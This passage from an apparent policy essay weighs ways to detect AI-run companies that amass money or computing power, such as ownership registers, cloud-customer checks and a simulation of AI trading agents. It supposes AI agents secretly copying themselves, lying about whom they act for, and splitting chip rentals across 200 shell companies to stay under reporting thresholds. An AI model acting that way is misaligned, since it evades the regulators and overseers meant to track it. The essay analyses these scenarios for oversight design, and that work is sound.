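| Reports above a threshold | Monitoring of payments and of large purchases of computing power | FinCEN dropped a plan to collect more data on cross-border payments | Banks, payment firms and cloud companies |
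| Confirmation by third parties | Customer checks by banks and computing providers | Banks must identify company owners; that rule does not cover cloud companies | Each bank or provider separately |
| Caps on size | Limits on what an agent may spend or rent | Only a proposal | The proposed register |

LoPucki argues for ownership registers. Legal scholars have compared agent identifiers with the checks banks make on customers. The comparisons with large-trader reports and position limits are inferences from the financial cases, and nobody has tested them on AI-run entities.

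In November, FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to expand recordkeeping on cross-border payments. The plan would have greatly lowered the threshold above which firms must collect and pass on identifying information about these payments, and extended the requirement to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. More records of small payments might have helped to link accounts, but somebody would still have had to connect those accounts to a common controller.

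*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for identifying AI agents. Agents would act through a new type of company, run by AI systems but owned by identifiable humans. The company would sign its actions with a secret digital key. A national register would list the owner and a matching public key, so a bank could check almost instantly that an agent acted for the company. The register could also record limits on each agent, such as a ban on commitments above $10,000. The signing technology already secures websites, but the register does not exist.

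LoPucki wanted to prohibit AI control of companies. Arbel and his co-authors would allow it and give honest users a reason to register, because a registered company could own property and enforce contracts. Their proposal would make wealth easier to see, but it would also let AI systems lawfully manage a great deal of it. Limiting each agent's commitments would not cap a company's total holdings.

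They do not expect enough users to register voluntarily. Agents might lie about who they act for, and some of their trading partners would also want anonymity or would prefer not to ask. Other people can be harmed without ever dealing with the agent, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, and so cannot check first. They therefore want a legal duty to register before an agent takes significant actions in public.

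An AI system needs computing power to run, so an obvious place to look for AI-run entities is among the customers of companies that rent out chips. Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent that secretly copied itself would struggle to buy computing power without a registered company, since sellers would prefer a customer they could sue. This assumes that sellers care more about being able to sue than about making the sale, but they would have little reason to sue a customer who pays in advance.

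Running a large model would require renting a fairly large number of servers, though smaller models need fewer. If a model takes up 5 terabytes of memory and a server with eight chips holds 640 gigabytes, running one copy takes eight servers. Many honest companies rent that many, so the order would justify asking who the customer is but would not be suspicious in itself.

A cloud company could also ask which model a customer is running. The Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems* proposes "know-your-model" checks and a digital link between each model and its hardware. It warns that agents could operate large numbers of invented identities, and recommends that several US agencies share data in a joint unit. But its argument is general and doesn't include an estimate of how many such identities the checks would catch. Knowing the model also doesn't establish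 who controls it, because thousands of unrelated customers may use the same one.

### 200 accounts with one controller

Suppose a country requires cloud providers to report anyone who rents more than 100 AI chips. One controller has 200 companies that rent 60 chips each, with 20 companies renting from each of ten cloud providers.

| Who adds up the chips | Chips linked to one customer or controller | Result |
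|---|---|---|
| A cloud company that treats each customer separately | 60 | No report |
| A cloud company that knows who controls its customers | 1,200 | A report from each of the ten |
| A regulator that combines the ten reports | 12,000 | The full total |

The threshold and accurate records of each rental are useless here without the second row. But the cloud companies don't need perfect information about ownership. If each could identify the common controller behind only two of its 20 accounts, it would find 120 chips and have to file a report. The regulator would then see 1,200 chips across the ten reports, enough to start asking about the rest.

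A cloud company that doesn't know the owners could look for accounts that behave alike, but this would also flag honest customers. If the ten companies had 50,000 honest customers between them, and the method flagged 1% of those along with 180 of the 200 accounts, 500 of the 680 flagged accounts, or nearly three-quarters, would be honest. The share could be higher if many customers behaved alike because they used the same AI model.

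Arbel and colleagues propose a rule that would require each of the 200 companies to name a human owner. They also expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage anyone from creating too many. That may deter small operations, but it would hardly deter this controller. If registration cost $1,000 and each chip cost $1 an hour, registering all 200 companies would cost $200,000, less than the $288,000 cost of using 12,000 chips for one day. The funding required for each company would have to be substantial to make a difference.

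### Where the analogy fails

Archegos and the Hunts had to reveal how much trouble they were in when they could no longer meet their margin calls. An AI-run company that had borrowed nothing would receive no margin calls and have no lenders to ask about its other accounts, so it could carry on for years, as Madoff did.

Wealth also tends to grow more slowly without borrowing, which gives regulators more time. If a company's assets earn 20% a year and it doesn't borrow, its capital would grow to 1.73 times the starting amount in three years. With leverage of 5, and ignoring interest, it would grow to eight times the starting amount. Annual reports would have been far too slow for Archegos but might be frequent enough for a company that doesn't borrow. The slower growth is less reassuring if the money comes from theft or from large numbers of agents doing paid work, since neither depends on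 investment returns.

An AI-run company's computing bill may be its closest equivalent to a margin call, because the company has to keep paying it and the provider has a regular opportunity to ask questions. But margin calls grow as losses on a position mount, whereas a profitable company can pay its computing bill indefinitely.

Regulators worry about a large borrowed position mainly because a forced sale can hurt lenders and other investors. A company without debts can usually wait for a better price, so its size alone does not create that risk. The concern about an AI system is instead what it might do with the money or computing power, and the financial cases provide no measure of how much would be too much. A futures exchange can base its limits on the supply available for delivery, but there is no comparable basis for limiting the total wealth or computing power of an AI-run company.

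Common control is also harder to define. Arbel and colleagues point out that exact copies of an agent may share its goals and trust one another, and they use this to explain how AI systems would organise themselves within one company. By the same reasoning, copies might cooperate across companies with different human owners, which a register of owners would not reveal. US disclosure rules treat investors who agree to act together as one holder, but two copies might pursue the same plan without any agreement, and without a message board like the one OpenAI's agents used.

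### When agents sell together without a common owner

Agents may also act alike simply because they use the same model or follow the same rules. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, October 2026) simulated a stock market in which AI agents manage money for many unrelated clients, using returns on 20 large American shares from 1990 to 2022. Each agent formed a view of the shares, checked the client's risk and traded, and the agents' combined trades moved prices.

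Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed down the whole market over five days. In the worst 1% of cases, the fall was at least 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market made the fall about 8.6 percentage points deeper.

Kohli found that having most clients rely on the same AI provider did not raise the risk to the market as a whole. The study used figures in which one provider had 80.5% of chatbot use, and the agents' opinions varied only about as much as those of two independent investors. Agents with the same opinion mostly sold one stock to buy another, which crowded particular stocks but left the total amount invested much the same.

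Automatic safety rules caused most of the market-wide selling. For example, an agent might halve a client's shareholdings once the client had lost 15%, or sell whenever prices became more volatile. When many agents followed such rules, they sold at the same time. Varying the rules, spreading trades over five days and capping the agents' total trading in stressed markets reduced the worst falls by 63%. Dividing clients equally among ten AI providers had no measurable effect.

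The finding on concentration partly reflects how Kohli built the model. The choice of provider affects an agent's opinions, but the safety rules work the same way for every provider. If real AI models decide for themselves when to cut risk, clients of one provider might all sell at once, and concentration could matter more. Kohli acknowledges that the simulated agents follow rules and are not language models. The simulation also leaves out traders who might buy when the agents sell, or sell ahead of them.

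Concentration did matter when a provider made a mistake. A false signal that reached only the dominant provider's clients lowered the market by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it reached the clients of one of ten equal providers.

An ownership register would not detect this kind of selling, because the clients have no common owner. Kohli instead proposes an index based on the agents' total trading, their effect on prices and the market's volatility. The index explained 56% of the variation in later falls across simulated markets that Kohli had not used to fit it. Provider concentration had no predictive value.

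The simulation also suggests that similar trades are poor evidence of common control, as the judge in the silver case found with two of the Huddlestons. Investigators would need other evidence, such as shared credentials, payments between the accounts or one person with authority over all of them.

### Privacy, cost and displacement

A register of every company's owners would hold personal details of millions of innocent people, and a leak could expose them all. Kohli proposes a way to monitor synchronised selling while protecting privacy. Each platform adds up its clients' trades, and a secure calculation combines the platforms' totals and adds a small random error. The regulator learns the overall figure but not what any client or platform did. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the typical error in measuring how independently the agents trade was 0.2%.

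Acting on such figures was harder. At the same setting, the random error triggered the cap on trading on an extra 23% of days, though the problem disappeared with 10 million clients. The method also can't find the controller of the 200 companies, because a market-wide total doesn't show the links that a regulator would need. Finding those links requires names, but the privacy risk would be smaller if only investigators could consult the register, as a 2017 bill that LoPucki describes would have required.

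The Treasury's main objection to the ownership register was its cost to law-abiding businesses. LoPucki had argued that most companies have a single owner, so naming that person would take almost no time. That is a fair answer about collecting names, but he also thought governments would have to verify identity documents with their issuers, which would cost more. If verification cost $20 a company, checking 10 million companies would cost $200 million.

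No AI system is known to have secretly built up wealth, so AI alone is a weak justification for spending that much. The case for a general register must still rest mainly on fraud and money laundering. However, abolishing the register doesn't remove the whole burden. Randall reports that financial advisers now have growing gaps in what they know about clients, and each firm must fill those gaps itself or accept them.

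Banks could concentrate their checks on the riskiest customers. FinCEN's November proposal includes this approach, which Travis Hill (2026), chairman of the US bank regulator the FDIC, welcomed. It makes sense for crimes that banks already know how to recognise. But banks have little experience of AI-run companies, so they may not know which customers to examine more closely.

Stricter rules may also drive companies elsewhere, as Amaranth moved its gas trades to an exchange without limits. LoPucki thought rules on AI-run companies would fail until nearly every jurisdiction adopted them. He cites an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, despite international standards that most governments have accepted, and 22% asked for no identity documents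 at all. The experiment predates the American reforms and their reversal.

Regulators could respond by checking companies where they do business instead of where they are registered. A bank or cloud company can ask customers from any country who controls them. Fewer firms can rent out thousands of advanced chips than can register a company, so the main providers might reach agreement more easily than governments would. Tracing money would still require cooperation between countries. LoPucki thought this cooperation would have to be automatic and in real time, which would mean changing treaties. The Financial Stability Board's trouble in getting regulators to share data on hedge funds suggests that this would take years.
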